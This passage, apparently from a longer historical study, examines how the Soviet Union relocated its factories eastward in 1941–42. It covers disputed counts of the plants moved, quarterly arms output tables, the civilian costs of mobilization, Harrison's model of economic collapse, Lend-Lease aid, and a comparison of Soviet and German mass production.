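Delay hampered the evacuation of the rest of the Kirov works. On 23 June Stalin raised the idea of moving it, and on 11 July the Committee told it to prepare. But the order to start at once came only on 26 August, when Molotov, Malenkov and Kosygin travelled to Leningrad to speed up the evacuation. Three days later the Germans cut the last railway out of the city.

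In October the government tried to get the remaining people and machines out by other routes. It sent equipment across Lake Ladoga by boat and planned to fly out 10,500 workers from the tank plants and other factories by 25 October. Shipments slowed when the lake froze and did not pick up again until the summer of 1942. Some workers and machines stayed in Leningrad until the end of the siege.

In this case, Stalin's quick reaction hardly shortened the decision lag. He asked about a move within a day of the invasion, but the effective order came nine weeks later. Harrison doubts that it makes sense to ask whether officials could have managed the evacuation more efficiently. The Kirov evacuation suggests that it does, at least for timing, because the factory moved a complete engine shop in July but got its tank shops out only in pieces after August. An earlier order would have interrupted tank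 production while the army was losing tanks rapidly, but the late order also interrupted it.

Plant 174, also in Leningrad, had to move twice. On 11 September 1941 the Committee ordered it to a locomotive repair works in Chkalov, now Orenburg, to build the T-50 tank. It had not finished unloading there when the Committee dropped the T-50 and, in March 1942, merged the plant with another in Omsk to make T-34s.

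| Plant | First order to leave | First output in the east | Result against plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirov diesel shop | 5 July 1941 | By end of 1941 | 204 of 500 engines in 1941 |
| Plant 183, Kharkov | 12 September 1941 | Early December 1941 | Deadline of 15 November missed by a few weeks |
| Plant 174, Leningrad | 11 September 1941 | June 1942 | 110 of 250 tanks in December 1942 |

Plants 174 and 183 received their orders within a day of each other, but one took three times as long as the other to deliver a tank. Harrison reports that some other plants evacuated in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

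### What the totals count

The usual total of 1,523 covers only large enterprises, and it stops at January 1942, before that summer's evacuations. According to Fassbender, as many as 50,000 enterprises may have moved if every workshop is counted.

It is unclear how many of the 1,523 evacuated plants made weapons. Edwards counts all of them as defence plants, while Bystrova counts 1,360. The latest Russian official history attributes only 412 evacuated plants to the five ministries for aircraft, tanks, guns, ammunition and mortars. Other ministries also supplied the army, but the gap is so large that the higher figures probably count steelworks, chemical plants and other suppliers as defence plants.

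An "evacuated enterprise" could be only part of a factory, so the total depends on how one counts. Under the plan for the four plants around Kharkov and Mariupol, plant 183 was to go to one site, an engine plant to another, the Mariupol steelworks to two, and the tractor factory to five. A historian could count four enterprises by departures or nine by arrivals. Some shipments went to the same place, so only seven sites were involved, and only plant 183 kept its own identity.

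This may explain some disagreements about where the factories went. The table shows a breakdown from the 1970s, which the historian V. N. Paramonov repeats, and adds the remainder and the percentages.

| Receiving region | Large enterprises | Share of 1,523 |
|---|---|---|
| Urals | 667 | 44% |
| Western Siberia | 244 | 16% |
| Volga | 226 | 15% |
| Eastern Siberia | 78 | 5% |
| Elsewhere, mainly Kazakhstan and Central Asia | 308 | 20% |

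Another historian, A. V. Speransky, puts the number in the Urals at 830 by the autumn of 1942. Samuelson reports 329 in the southern Urals alone, more than historians had assumed, but he says his figure includes parts of enterprises. For arms factories in Siberia, published counts range from 96 to 124.

Estimates of how many plants restarted are no more reliable. G. A. Kumanev, for many years the leading Russian specialist, wrote that 1,200 were working by mid-1942 but gave no source. V. S. Simonov puts the number at more than 1,300 and considers the evacuation complete by spring 1942. Neither figure shows how much of their former output the plants had regained. In the tank industry, Melnikov found that 14 plants had started up in the Urals, not 17 as earlier histories claimed.

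According to Manley, 914,380 railway wagons had gone east with people, machinery, raw materials and goods by 20 November 1941. That is about 6,100 a day since the Evacuation Council was created. The four plants in the Kharkov plan were among the most important in the country, but they were to use only 14,090 wagons, 1.5 per cent of the total. Harrison estimates that the evacuation moved up to one eighth of all Soviet industrial assets, but he calls this a rough figure.

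The number of people evacuated is the least certain figure. Manley puts it at about 16.5 million between June 1941 and the autumn of 1942, slightly below the range of 17 to 25 million in Edwards. Manley describes one group who paid a railwayman to attach their carriage to trains bound for Tashkent, although their papers named other destinations. Officials could easily have missed such people or counted them twice. Most evacuees were not factory workers, so the total is a poor guide to how much skilled labour reached the new plants.

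### The second wave in 1942

By the end of 1941, unloading trains had become as urgent as loading them. Some machines had been sitting in wagons for months, and the railways needed the wagons. On 25 December the government replaced the Evacuation Council with a committee for clearing the backlog of freight. After two more reorganizations in the spring, the army controlled the railways. Potemkina (2023), in *Советский опыт управления эвакогрузами в 1941–1942 гг*, describes the management of evacuated freight over these two years as a shift from extreme centralization to local initiative.

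The second wave of evacuation began when the Germans advanced towards Stalingrad and the Caucasus. It was smaller than the first, mainly because less was at risk. According to figures reproduced in Haynes's *The USSR Home Front and World War II*, 10.3 million people had lived in the territory the Germans took between July and November 1942, compared with 74.5 million in the territory they took in 1941.

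Some of the equipment was in danger for a second time, because two of the five sites chosen for the Kharkov tractor factory's machines were in Stalingrad, which had seemed safe in September 1941. Stalin resisted moving civilians out of the city, as he had in Leningrad, because he did not want to signal a retreat.

The total number of evacuation wagons rose from 914,380 in November 1941 to more than 1.5 million a year later, so at least 585,000 went east after the period usually described as the height of the evacuation. Many of these must have travelled in the winter of 1941–42, which means the second wave accounts for only part of the increase. Wendy Goldman and Donald Filtzer, whose book *Fortress Dark and Stern* (2021) Haynes reviews, instead divide the evacuation into three waves. They separate the chaotic departures up to September 1941 from those of late 1941, when much of Moscow was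 evacuated. This division makes sense for factories, because a plant that left in July usually had more time to pack than one that left in October.

### What official and archival histories can show

In the 1960s, Soviet historians settled on an account that presented the evacuation as unique in history and credited its success to public ownership and central planning. Ermolov points out that they judged it by how many plants moved and how soon production resumed, and usually ignored lost machines and workers. Plant 183 was a great success by these criteria. Official histories are still useful for dates and totals, but not for finding out how much of a factory arrived.

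Western historians had little access to the relevant archives before the 1990s. They could establish who had authority over the evacuation, but they could not easily check published claims about a plant against the ministry's files. Harrison based his description of improvised rule by individual leaders partly on two articles by Sanford Lieberman from the 1980s.

Manley uses memoirs, diaries, letters and official reports. These are very good sources on the journey and on how behaviour differed from instructions, but passengers seldom knew what was in the freight wagons. Larry Holmes's *Stalin's World War II Evacuations* (2017) studies Kirov, a city that received evacuees. A local study can follow decisions in detail, but it cannot show whether other cities had the same experience.

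In *Fortress Dark and Stern*, Goldman and Filtzer cover the whole country using material from five major archives in Moscow. Library Journal's review quotes their conclusion that moving industry was the "single most significant factor in the Soviet victory". Archives can document the move, but ranking it above every other cause of victory requires a separate argument about what would have happened without it. Australian Book Review's reviewer, who studied in the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, writes in *Miracles on the home front* that the book tells basically the same story her Russian friends told then.

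Central archives have their own bias, because many of their reports come from officials who had to show that they had carried out orders. The cheerful reports from Kharkov, for example, came from the Evacuation Council's own files. Records of what arrived, held in regional archives, can correct such reports. Samuelson's brief for the Stockholm School of Economics describes documents from Chelyabinsk that include managers' complaints as well as their achievements, but that region received some of the best equipment. Samuelson says that historians still have to explain how the railways moved factories east and armies west at the same time.

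Historians still disagree, even with access to the archives. In a separate book on the tank industry, Ermolov calls its evacuation successful because it saved enough machines and workers for mass production. Melnikov, who studied the same industry, stresses late orders, lost capacity and the lack of a single plan for where plants should go. They disagree less about the facts than about how to judge the outcome. Ermolov compares it with losing the factories altogether, while Melnikov compares it with what Soviet historians had claimed.

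## What the evacuation cost and how far it explains Soviet output in 1942

The evacuation saved factories that the Soviet Union would otherwise have lost, but it stopped their production in the worst months of the war. Soviet arms output jumped in the summer of 1941, fell back in the winter and was close to its wartime peak by the end of 1942. Relocated plants explain only part of this recovery. The recovery left so few resources for civilians that the whole economy nearly broke down.

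### Output quarter by quarter

*The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II* (Harrison 1994) gives average monthly output for each quarter, mostly from Soviet archives. For aircraft, the figures for the first two quarters of 1941 are both the half-year average.

| Monthly average | Aircraft | Heavy and medium tanks | Light tanks | Guns | Small arms (thousands) | Cartridges (millions) | Shells, bombs and mortar rounds (millions) |
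|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941, 1st quarter | 993 | 265 | 83 | 1,247 | 162 | 305 | 3.8 |
| 2nd quarter | 993 | 365 | 90 | 2,020 | 179 | 346 | 5.3 |
| 3rd quarter | 2,200 | 477 | 184 | 4,605 | 347 | 510 | 9.9 |
| 4th quarter | 1,059 | 384 | 348 | 5,644 | 291 | 284 | 8.7 |
| 1942, 1st quarter | 1,247 | 715 | 845 | 7,990 | 370 | 243 | 6.3 |
| 2nd quarter | 2,001 | 1,084 | 1,029 | 9,889 | 443 | 333 | 8.7 |
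| 3rd quarter | 2,463 | 1,549 | 818 | 12,781 | 501 | 395 | 13.7 |
| 4th quarter | 2,768 | 1,688 | 512 | 12,037 | 472 | 400 | 14.7 |

In the winter of 1941, aircraft output halved, output of heavy and medium tanks fell by a fifth, and output of small arms fell by a sixth. All three were lowest in the last quarter of 1941. Ammunition output was lowest a quarter later, probably because it depended on metals and chemicals that the rest of industry could no longer supply. Total gun output never fell, although output of anti-aircraft guns dropped by more than three-quarters.

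The date of recovery also varied by product. Output of tanks and small arms was above its summer 1941 level by the first quarter of 1942, but aircraft and shells took until the third quarter. Annual average output of cartridges did not pass its summer 1941 level until 1944.

Civilian production reached its low point later than production of most weapons. According to an official report that Harrison quotes, industrial output declined from September 1941 and was half the prewar level by the end of the year. Factories had almost stopped making rolled non-ferrous metal, cable and ball bearings, and daily rail shipments had fallen to a third of their prewar level.

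Harrison gives only annual estimates for civilian industry, which put output at 88 per cent of the 1940 level in 1941, 40 per cent in 1942 and 43 per cent in 1943. If civilian factories kept up their 1940 pace until the invasion, they averaged about three-quarters of it in the second half of 1941. Civilian output was therefore lowest in 1942, when arms output was growing fastest.

### Where the additional weapons came from

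Factories that had not yet moved made the first gains in output, in the third quarter of 1941. Even the quickest evacuated plants needed up to three months to restart, so few can have added much in that quarter. Harrison attributes the early gains to spare capacity, longer hours and civilian factories that had already made some arms before the war. These gains accounted for two-thirds of the increase in aircraft output between the second quarter of 1941 and the last quarter of 1942, but less than a tenth of the increase in heavy and medium tanks.

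The aircraft industry then had to recover what it had lost. Harrison reports that the share of Soviet aircraft factories east of the Urals rose from 7 to 77 per cent between 1940 and 1942, a bigger shift than in any other arms industry. Relocated plants were therefore probably indispensable for aircraft. But the figure does not distinguish them from new plants or those already in the east, and it measures the location of factories rather than how much they produced.

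There seems to be no sound estimate of how much Soviet output in 1942 came from relocated plants. Harrison's rough figure of up to one-eighth refers to industrial assets. The relocated plants' share of arms output could have been far higher, because the evacuation included most of the country's defence plant, as Harrison (1990) writes in *Stalinist Industrialisation and the Test of War*.

Even complete records might not show how much the evacuation added to output where evacuated machines went into existing factories. At Nizhny Tagil, for example, workers used machines from Kharkov to build T-34 tanks in a wagon works built in the 1930s, and nobody can say how many of the tanks to credit to the evacuation and how many to the earlier investment. That investment was uneven. Harrison notes that the first five-year plan opened up the interior but that the government then scarcely continued the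 policy before the war.

How much the evacuation added to Soviet output also depends on the alternative. It added everything the evacuated plants later produced if the Germans would otherwise have captured them, but it meant losing months of production compared with a war in which the front had held further west.

Converted civilian factories mattered most in ammunition, which is simple to make but was needed by the army in enormous quantities. In 1943 the ammunition ministry produced only half of the ammunition by value. About a third came from outside the arms ministries, including from the timber and chemical industries.

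Growth in the arms industry can also be divided by how much labour went in and how much each hour produced. Harrison estimates that value added in specialized defence production rose 3.7-fold between 1940 and 1942, while employment rose from 1.8 to 2.7 million. For working hours, Harrison (1989), in *Total Output and the Productivity of Labour in Soviet Industry, 1940-1945*, cites a rise of 22 per cent, a figure from Nikolai Voznesensky, the wartime head of the planning agency. Combining these figures gives:

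growth in value added = growth in workers × growth in hours per worker × growth in value added per hour

3.7 ≈ 1.5 × 1.22 × 2.0

Additional workers account for about 31 per cent of the growth, longer hours for 15 per cent and higher output per hour for 54 per cent, calculated in logarithms so that the three shares add up. The share for output per hour is only approximate, because it is the remainder after subtracting the other two and the figure for hours covers manual workers in all of industry. It also overlaps with the contribution of relocated plants, since many of the more productive workers were in those plants.

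Productivity rose largely because factories made long runs of standard weapons. Arms prices, which followed costs closely, were 34 per cent below their 1940 level in 1942 and 39 per cent below it in 1943, so most of the savings came early. Harrison traces these savings to the middle of the 1930s, when the government forced arms factories to adopt mass production and interchangeable parts. Engineers trained in craft methods resisted because they were used to improving designs during production. If the government had not forced the change then, the factories would have had to learn mass production during the evacuation.

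New workers were essential too. In early 1942 the aircraft ministry had 215,000 unfilled jobs, and four other arms ministries had another 150,000. During the year, the six main arms ministries took on 853,000 people, equal to about a third of their workforce in September 1943. The state conscripted a third of these recruits from civilians without jobs. Volunteers, transfers and similar sources supplied 23 per cent, training schools 21 per cent, the army 15 per cent and the prison camps 8 per cent.

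### The price in the rear

Soviet national income fell by a third between 1940 and 1942, but the burden was very uneven. Harrison estimates value added by sector at the prices of 1937:

| Billion rubles | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1942 as % of 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence industry | 10.5 | 16.8 | 38.7 | 47.8 | 369 |
| Armed forces | 7.9 | 11.1 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 220 |
| Civilian industry | 64.5 | 56.5 | 26.1 | 27.8 | 40 |
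| Farming | 69.9 | 44.1 | 27.4 | 30.5 | 39 |
| Transport and communications | 19.3 | 17.8 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 53 |
| Construction | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 30 |
| Whole economy | 253.9 | 218.7 | 166.8 | 185.4 | 66 |

Most of this decline had causes other than the evacuation. By 1942 the population under Soviet control had fallen to two-thirds of its prewar level. If output per head had held steady, the output of farming and civilian industry would have fallen to about two-thirds as well. It fell to two-fifths, so output per head dropped by about 40 per cent. Some of the drop in output per head came from losing the fertile land of Ukraine and the mines of the Donets Basin, and the rest came from mobilization and disorder.

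Nobody has measured how much the evacuation affected Soviet output in 1942, but its effects were serious. The relocated factories needed power, transport, housing and food in regions that had little to spare. Semyon Ginzburg, the wartime minister for construction, recalled rebuilding a Moscow steelworks in the Urals in 75 days during the first winter. Harrison argues that rebuilding the factories was only the first step, so such feats don't prove that moving industry was cheaper in an emergency than it would have been in peacetime, as a defender of Stalin's policies could claim. The eastern economy was still near collapse in 1942, and in many ways its crisis was deeper than that of 1941.

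Farming lost workers, horses and machinery to the war. Conscription and the loss of territory cut the number of people working on collective farms from 35 million in January 1941 to 15 million two years later. Vera Ulyanova, who worked on a farm near Moscow, recalled eight or ten women harnessing themselves together to pull a plough. The grain harvest was much smaller in 1942 than in 1940, but the state took 47 per cent of it, up from 38 per cent. Some farms handed over their seed and had to borrow it back for sowing.

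These deliveries kept soldiers and munitions workers alive, mainly on bread. Others depended on garden plots and on markets where food cost almost six times as much in 1942 as in 1940. Harrison estimates that total consumption halved between those years.

Recorded death rates rose from 18 per thousand people in 1940 to 24 in 1942, and the true figures were probably higher. In Siberian towns, far from the fighting, the rate reached 29. Rates fell after 1942, but Harrison attributes this to the weakest having already died, not to better conditions. He thinks at least 2,000 civilians probably died prematurely on an average day in 1942, or more than 700,000 over the year. Most of them were in besieged Leningrad or in labour camps, so not all these deaths can be blamed on the arms drive.

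The government also tightened its control over workers. It cut holidays and introduced compulsory overtime as soon as the war began. A decree of 26 December 1941 put arms workers under something close to military discipline. Military tribunals tried about 200,000 people a year for leaving their jobs without permission, and could sentence them to several years in prison or a labour camp.

Harrison doubts that these punishments raised output much. He thinks their main benefit was to convince people that nobody would gain by waiting while others did the work. Productivity fell in Soviet coal mines despite the coercion, and it also fell in British and Japanese mines, while arms workers became more productive in all the main warring countries.

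Most prisoners worked in mining, logging and construction, and camps supplied relatively few workers to the arms ministries. But Stalin's war cabinet ordered new penal colonies next to factories, with 225,000 inmates. One in five prisoners in the camp system died in 1942. *Gulag, WWII and the Long-run Patterns of Soviet City Growth* (Mikhailova 2012) matched evacuated enterprises and camps to the nearest towns. Among towns far from the front, the correlation between receiving an enterprise and having a camp was 0.41. Officials may have chosen places where prisoners could relieve a labour shortage, or the state may have favoured the same towns for industry all along.

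### How much mobilization was too much

By 1942 the arms industry was taking resources that it would soon need other industries to replace. According to official figures that Harrison cites, its share of rolled steel rose from 13 per cent in 1940 to 49 per cent in 1942, its share of fuel and power from 19 to 75 per cent, and its share of transport from 11 to 44 per cent. The definitions may differ between the two years. If the total supply of fuel and power also halved, as his account suggests, other users were left with about 15 per cent of the fuel and power they had used in 1940.

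Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, distinguishes the minimum spending needed to replace the army's losses of soldiers and weapons from the minimum needed to keep civilians alive and replace worn-out machinery. He suggests that Soviet output in 1942 was too small to cover both. The army and its stock of weapons grew that year, while the population and the stock of machinery shrank. A country can sustain this for a time, but eventually the tank factories run out of steel, and the steelworks run out of coal and healthy workers.

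Soviet leaders understood this by the winter of 1941. They tried to revive heavy industry, transport and farming with emergency programmes, but could not give these priority for long while the army was retreating. Coherent policies followed only after the victory at Stalingrad.

Output of some weapons fell after the third quarter of 1942. In 1943, monthly output of guns and small arms averaged about 15 per cent less than in that quarter, and output of light tanks 45 per cent less, though factories were also switching from light tanks to heavier ones. These cuts freed steel and labour, but there is little sign that the government ordered a general cut in arms output to save the civilian economy. Value added in the defence industry still grew by 24 per cent in 1943, compared with 130 per cent in 1942. The relief for civilians came mainly from this slower growth, together with the recovery of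 total output and more foreign aid.

### Why the economy did not collapse

Russia's economy disintegrated in the First World War, although Germany sent only a small part of its forces against Russia. Harrison therefore finds it surprising that the Soviet economy survived 1942. He explains this with a model in which each citizen chooses to serve either the war effort, as a "mouse", or themselves, as a "rat". He stresses that mice serve because they expect to gain more by it, not because they are morally better.

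The reward for serving is a share in the benefits of defending the country. This reward shrinks as more people defect, because output falls and defeat becomes more likely.

The reward for defecting falls at first and then rises. The first few thieves find plenty to steal and run little risk. As others join them, there is less to take and the authorities become more watchful. But once defeat looks likely, seizing tools, livestock or land becomes more rewarding, because the occupiers may let people keep what they hold. Punishment also becomes less likely as loyalists lose control.

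Harrison draws these rewards as curves without numbers, so the table uses invented numbers to illustrate them. The last two columns show the reward for serving after the country has lost some of its wealth.

| Share of people defecting | Reward for defecting | Reward for serving | After a loss of 10 | After a loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
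| 20% | 70 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 30% | 50 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 80% | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Harrison's model, the share of defectors settles at 10 per cent before any losses. If fewer people defect, more will find it worthwhile, and if somewhat more defect, some will return to serving. But if the share passes 60 per cent, which he calls the point of collapse, defecting becomes the better choice and everyone ends up defecting.

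After a loss of 10, the stable level of defection rises to 20 per cent and the point of collapse falls to 50 per cent. After a loss of 20, both are 30 per cent, and any further loss makes defecting the better choice no matter how many people stay loyal. A country can therefore lose wealth for some time with little visible effect and then collapse after one more small loss.

Harrison argues that the Soviet Union was close to this position in 1942. He cites the looting in Moscow in October 1941, when people wrongly believed that Stalin had fled. Many reports described collective farmers secretly agreeing how to divide the fields among themselves before the Germans arrived. People also looted evacuation trains and forged ration cards.

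Stalin could do little to increase the reward for loyalty, so he reduced the reward for defecting. In August 1941 he ordered penalties for the families of soldiers who surrendered. In July 1942 he put military police behind the lines to shoot men who retreated without orders. He also suppressed news of defeats, because people who expected others to give up had more reason to give up themselves. Hitler unintentionally helped him by offering ordinary Russians almost nothing, neither private land nor an honourable surrender.

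The model explains how the same people could support a war effort in one situation and abandon it in another, but the evidence that the Soviet Union was near the threshold is indirect. Theft and desertion were widespread, but under the model a good deal of both can occur even in a stable country. Harrison concedes that it is impossible to measure how close the country was to collapse, although he has no doubt that it was close.

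He also assumes that the chance of defeat depends only on production. This fits poorly with the Moscow panic, one of his best examples, which broke out because the German army was close and people thought the government had gone.

In earlier work, Harrison emphasized institutions more. Collective farms, compulsory deliveries and rationing forced the countryside to share the hunger, which the Tsar's government had failed to do. This is compatible with the explanation that people kept working because they expected others to, since a worker who can count on a bread ration has more reason to stay at the factory. But it credits the state's control of food, rather than those expectations, with keeping the economy from collapsing.

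### Allied aid

Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid programme, provided supplies to the Soviet Union without charge, and Britain also sent aid. Harrison estimates that, in real terms, foreign supplies added about 5 per cent to Soviet national income in 1942 and 10 per cent in both 1943 and 1944. The Soviet budget recorded Lend-Lease revenues of 13.8 billion rubles in 1942, 18.2 billion in 1943, 37 billion in 1944 and 23.7 billion in 1945. These sums are a poor guide to the quantity of supplies because officials set the prices.

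Foreign aid came too late and was too small to explain most of the recovery in Soviet arms output in 1942. The Red Army fought mainly with Soviet-made weapons throughout the war. Foreign supplies, which included a million miles of telephone cable, mattered more for transport, communications, fuel and food.

Even so, a small amount of aid could matter a great deal to an economy with severe shortages. If all the aid went to the war effort, it reduced the military burden on the country's own output from 61 to 56 per cent of national income in 1942, and from 61 to 51 per cent in 1943. Harrison argues that aid increased the reward for loyalty and so moved the economy away from collapse. In the invented example, aid worth 10 would move a country from the last column back to the one before it, where the share of defectors could rise from 20 to almost 50 per cent before the war effort collapsed.

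According to Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin said several times that the Soviet Union would have lost the war without this aid. This is second-hand, but Stalin had little reason to exaggerate his debt to the Americans. But aid alone was not enough. Harrison points out that sub-Saharan Africa has received about as much relative to its income in recent years, with very mixed results. The Soviet Union had factories, railways and an army that could use the supplies at once.

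### Recovering an industry and creating one

Soviet monthly aircraft output rose from 1,059 in the last quarter of 1941 to 2,768 a year later. The industry had taken much longer to build up, from 96 aircraft a month in 1930 to 343 in 1933, 503 in 1937 and 880 in 1940. Tanks are a partial exception, since monthly output rose from 14 in 1930 to 292 in 1933, but it had fallen to 130 by 1937.

The factories of 1942 could grow quickly because much of what they needed already existed. They had machines from the west and the east, and they were already building weapons such as the T-34 tank and the Pe-2 bomber in 1941. They also had managers and skilled workers who knew mass production, although hundreds of thousands of other workers were new. Harrison estimates that gross investment in the economy as a whole was zero in 1942. Builders put up new halls for evacuated plants, but the country was using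 up its stock of machinery and buildings faster than it replaced it.

The rapid growth of 1942 is therefore good evidence of how fast a state can restore and expand an existing industry, but much weaker evidence of how fast it can create one without proven designs, suitable machines or experienced staff. The German invasion also made people willing to accept sacrifices they would have resisted in peacetime, since the alternative was enslavement or extermination.

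## Whether the form of government explains the difference

Germany and the Soviet Union were both dictatorships, yet Soviet arms output neared its peak about a year and a half before German output did. Dictatorship alone therefore cannot explain why the Soviet Union mobilized faster. It could still have sped up or slowed down both countries compared with democracies, and the two regimes may have used their power differently.

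### Why a dictatorship might mobilize faster

A dictator can act without waiting for a legislature. Harrison argues that Soviet industry would have adapted too slowly in 1941, when speed mattered more than coordination, if Stalin had not ruled by personal order and decree. The United States took much longer to settle who was in charge. According to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996), 45 months passed between the creation of the first mobilization agency, the War Resources Board, in August 1939 and the last, the Office of War Mobilization, in May 1943. American planners had studied the failures of the First World War for two decades and expected to do better.

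The slow growth of these agencies did not hold up weapons production for nearly as long. On Harrison's logistic curve, American war production had reached about 84 per cent of its peak by May 1943, so most of the conversion took place before the final agency existed.

Dictatorships can also force people to work, but this does not explain the Soviet lead, because Germany relied on forced labour in its arms factories far more than the Soviet Union did. By 1944, according to Harrison and Voth, one in five civilian workers in German industry, transport and farming was a foreigner, and many of these foreigners were forced to work.

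The argument that dictatorships can cut consumption further fits the Soviet Union better than Germany. Soviet consumption halved between 1940 and 1942, while German civilian consumption in 1943 was 20 per cent below its 1939 peak. Harrison and Voth explain German restraint by the memory of 1918, when hunger and strikes ended in revolution. Nazi leaders believed there was a limit to what civilians would bear and did not want to test it. Britain's elected government severely restricted clothing, fuel, transport and household goods, though it kept calories per person almost constant.

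### Why a dictatorship might mobilize more slowly

People who fear their leader may keep bad news from him, or he may punish them for delivering it. Harrison thinks Stalin's intolerance of other views may have made him easier to deceive. In June 1941, Hitler misled Stalin about whether an attack was likely and where the main blow would fall. In the spring of 1942, a second deception led Stalin to expect the summer offensive at Moscow instead of in the south. Each mistake helped the Germans take territory and industry. But Harrison points out that Japan surprised the democratic United States in December 1941 despite many accurate warnings.

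Stalin's refusal to allow evacuation planning seems a clearer case of a dictator slowing his own country down, but how much harm it did is uncertain. When factories had to leave the south in 1942, officials understood what an evacuation required, but the disorder and losses were similar to those of 1941. Harrison suspects that a shortage of workers and railway wagons was the main constraint both times.

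Rivalry between agencies, another common explanation for German slowness, may have held Germany back, but it was not peculiar to Germany or to dictatorships. The German aviation ministry kept control of aircraft production until 1944. Stalin's deputies also ran their industries with little coordination in 1941, and American agencies competed for the same resources.

Dictatorships may also find it harder to borrow for war, because lenders have less assurance that a ruler without institutional limits will repay them, an argument that Desch (2002) describes in *Democracy and Victory*. Germany got around the problem partly by plunder, which is available to a dictatorship only after it has won some battles. One estimate that Harrison and Voth cite puts the net wartime contribution of occupied and dependent Europe at 93.6 billion Reichsmarks, close to a year of prewar German output.

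Finally, a government that rules without consent may have to reward people for cooperating. The Soviet regime could deport millions of peasants, but it still found it useful to reward them. The collective farms gave farmers little reason to work harder, because the state took its share of the crop before they received theirs. Harrison reports that in 1941 the authorities promised half the harvest to workers who gathered it near the front. In 1942, they offered a percentage of whatever a farm produced above its plan.

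### Harrison's argument by elimination

Since these mechanisms affected both dictatorships, Harrison looked for a difference between them. He first tried to rule out the explanations that might favour the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union had no obvious advantage in industrial capacity, because its industrial workforce was similar in size to Germany's and German workers produced more. In 1940, the Soviet Union made about as much steel as Germany but only 47 per cent as many metal-cutting machine tools. Harrison draws no firm conclusion from such figures, because they leave out Soviet oil as well as most finished goods, in which Germany was stronger.

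The Soviet Union also had almost 50 times as much land as Germany, and 49 million farm workers to Germany's 11 million, but much of this land and labor was hard to use. Mines in remote areas needed railways before they could supply factories. A Soviet farm worker produced only a third as much as other Soviet workers, and it took nearly three-fifths of the workforce to feed the country, while a quarter of Germany's workforce produced most of its food. Taking peasants off Soviet farms therefore soon caused food shortages, and the government had to send some workers back.

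Preparations before the war did not clearly favour the Soviet Union either. By 1940, both countries had invested heavily in arms and heavy industry, and both had unrealistic mobilization plans. Productivity had also fallen in both. Output per hour in Soviet industry dropped by about a fifth between 1939 and 1941, nearly as much as output per worker in German munitions. Both countries therefore had labour and machines that they could put to better use later.

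The remaining possible explanation is how the factories worked. Harrison concludes that the Soviet Union committed itself to mass production (long runs of standard weapons with interchangeable parts), while Germany did not until late in the war. His most direct evidence is the number of weapon types each country was making in 1944. The totals in the last row are simple sums.

| Types in production, 1944 | Germany, January | Germany, after Speer's reforms | Soviet Union |
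|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery | 26 | 8 | 5 |
| Anti-tank guns | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Anti-aircraft guns | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Tanks and armoured vehicles | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Aircraft | 42 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 108 | 23 | 34 |

In January 1944, German industry was making about three times as many types as Soviet industry. Each additional type shortens production runs, makes parts and tools harder to share, and complicates repairs. Overy, whom Harrison quotes, found that the German army had 151 makes of lorry and 150 kinds of motorcycle in the middle of the war.

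Soviet aircraft production was not completely standardized either. Between 1941 and 1945, 34 factories built 23 models in 70 separate production runs, averaging 2,039 aircraft each. The eight longest runs averaged almost 11,000 aircraft and made up 60 per cent of output, while the other 62 averaged about 900. In the longest run, a single factory built 15,099 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft.

Productivity rose earlier in the Soviet Union, as expected if it adopted mass production sooner. Value added per hour in Soviet engineering and metalworking was 82 per cent above its 1940 level by 1942 and 113 per cent above it by 1944. Output per worker in German munitions had only returned to its 1939 level by 1942, but was at least 60 per cent higher in 1944. The two series measure different things, so the timing of the gains is more informative than their size.

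### "Policy, not system"

Speer blamed German problems on "overbred organisation", and Overy has contrasted the Soviet Union with Germany's rigid bureaucracy. Harrison doubts that bureaucracy was the difference, because soldiers in both countries bought weapons through a bureaucratic system and had enough influence to get what they wanted. German officers asked for specialized weapons, frequent improvements and a fine finish, while Soviet officers accepted less variety and fewer improvements in return for large numbers of cheap, robust weapons that conscripts could use. Harrison therefore concludes that on the demand side the difference lay in "policy, not system".

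Harrison's account of the factories gives the political system a larger role. In his view, mass production had to overcome a tradition of skilled craft work in both countries. The Soviet regime attacked this tradition repeatedly. It destroyed rural handicrafts in 1929–30, encouraged young factory workers to revolt against craft practices, and renewed the campaign in the mid-1930s. He also counts the purges of 1937–38 as part of the process. By 1940, the Soviet Union had 2.1 million people in artisan industry, compared with 5.3 million in Germany in 1939. The Nazi regime, by contrast, courted skilled workers and expanded apprenticeships. Germany still had half a million engineering apprentices near the end of the war.

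If this account is right, Soviet coercion helped clear the way for mass production years before the invasion. But coercion was not necessary, since American industry adopted mass production without any such campaign. Dictatorships do not always clear the way for mass production either, since the Nazi regime did almost the opposite.

### How well the mass-production explanation holds up

The table of weapon types is from 1944, when the Soviet lead was already shrinking, so it cannot show directly that excessive variety held Germany back in 1942, when the lead was largest. The numbers also depend heavily on what counts as a type. Overy found as many as 425 German aircraft models and variants in production at one point, ten times the 42 in the table. Harrison argues that differences in definition probably don't explain the whole gap, which seems reasonable for artillery (26 to 5) but less certain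 for aircraft.

He gives no German production runs to compare with the Soviet ones. The Ju 88 bomber would probably compare respectably, since German companies built about 14,000 of them, though at several sites.

The audit studies of German aircraft makers appeared after Harrison's comparison and weaken part of it. The Ju 88 programme was an early attempt at mass production, so a lack of interest in the method cannot explain why it took more than three years to run smoothly. But the aviation ministry often switched factories from one aircraft to another, which supports Harrison's criticism of the military as a customer.

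Some of the evidence on productivity conflicts. Harrison cites Overy's finding that the German aircraft workforce grew by 50 per cent early in the war while the number of finished aircraft grew by only 15 per cent, but the audits show value added per worker rising in 1940 and 1941. Both could be true if companies were building heavier aircraft or more parts, or if the seven audited companies did better than the rest of the industry. The fall in productivity is easier to accept for the arms industry as a whole.

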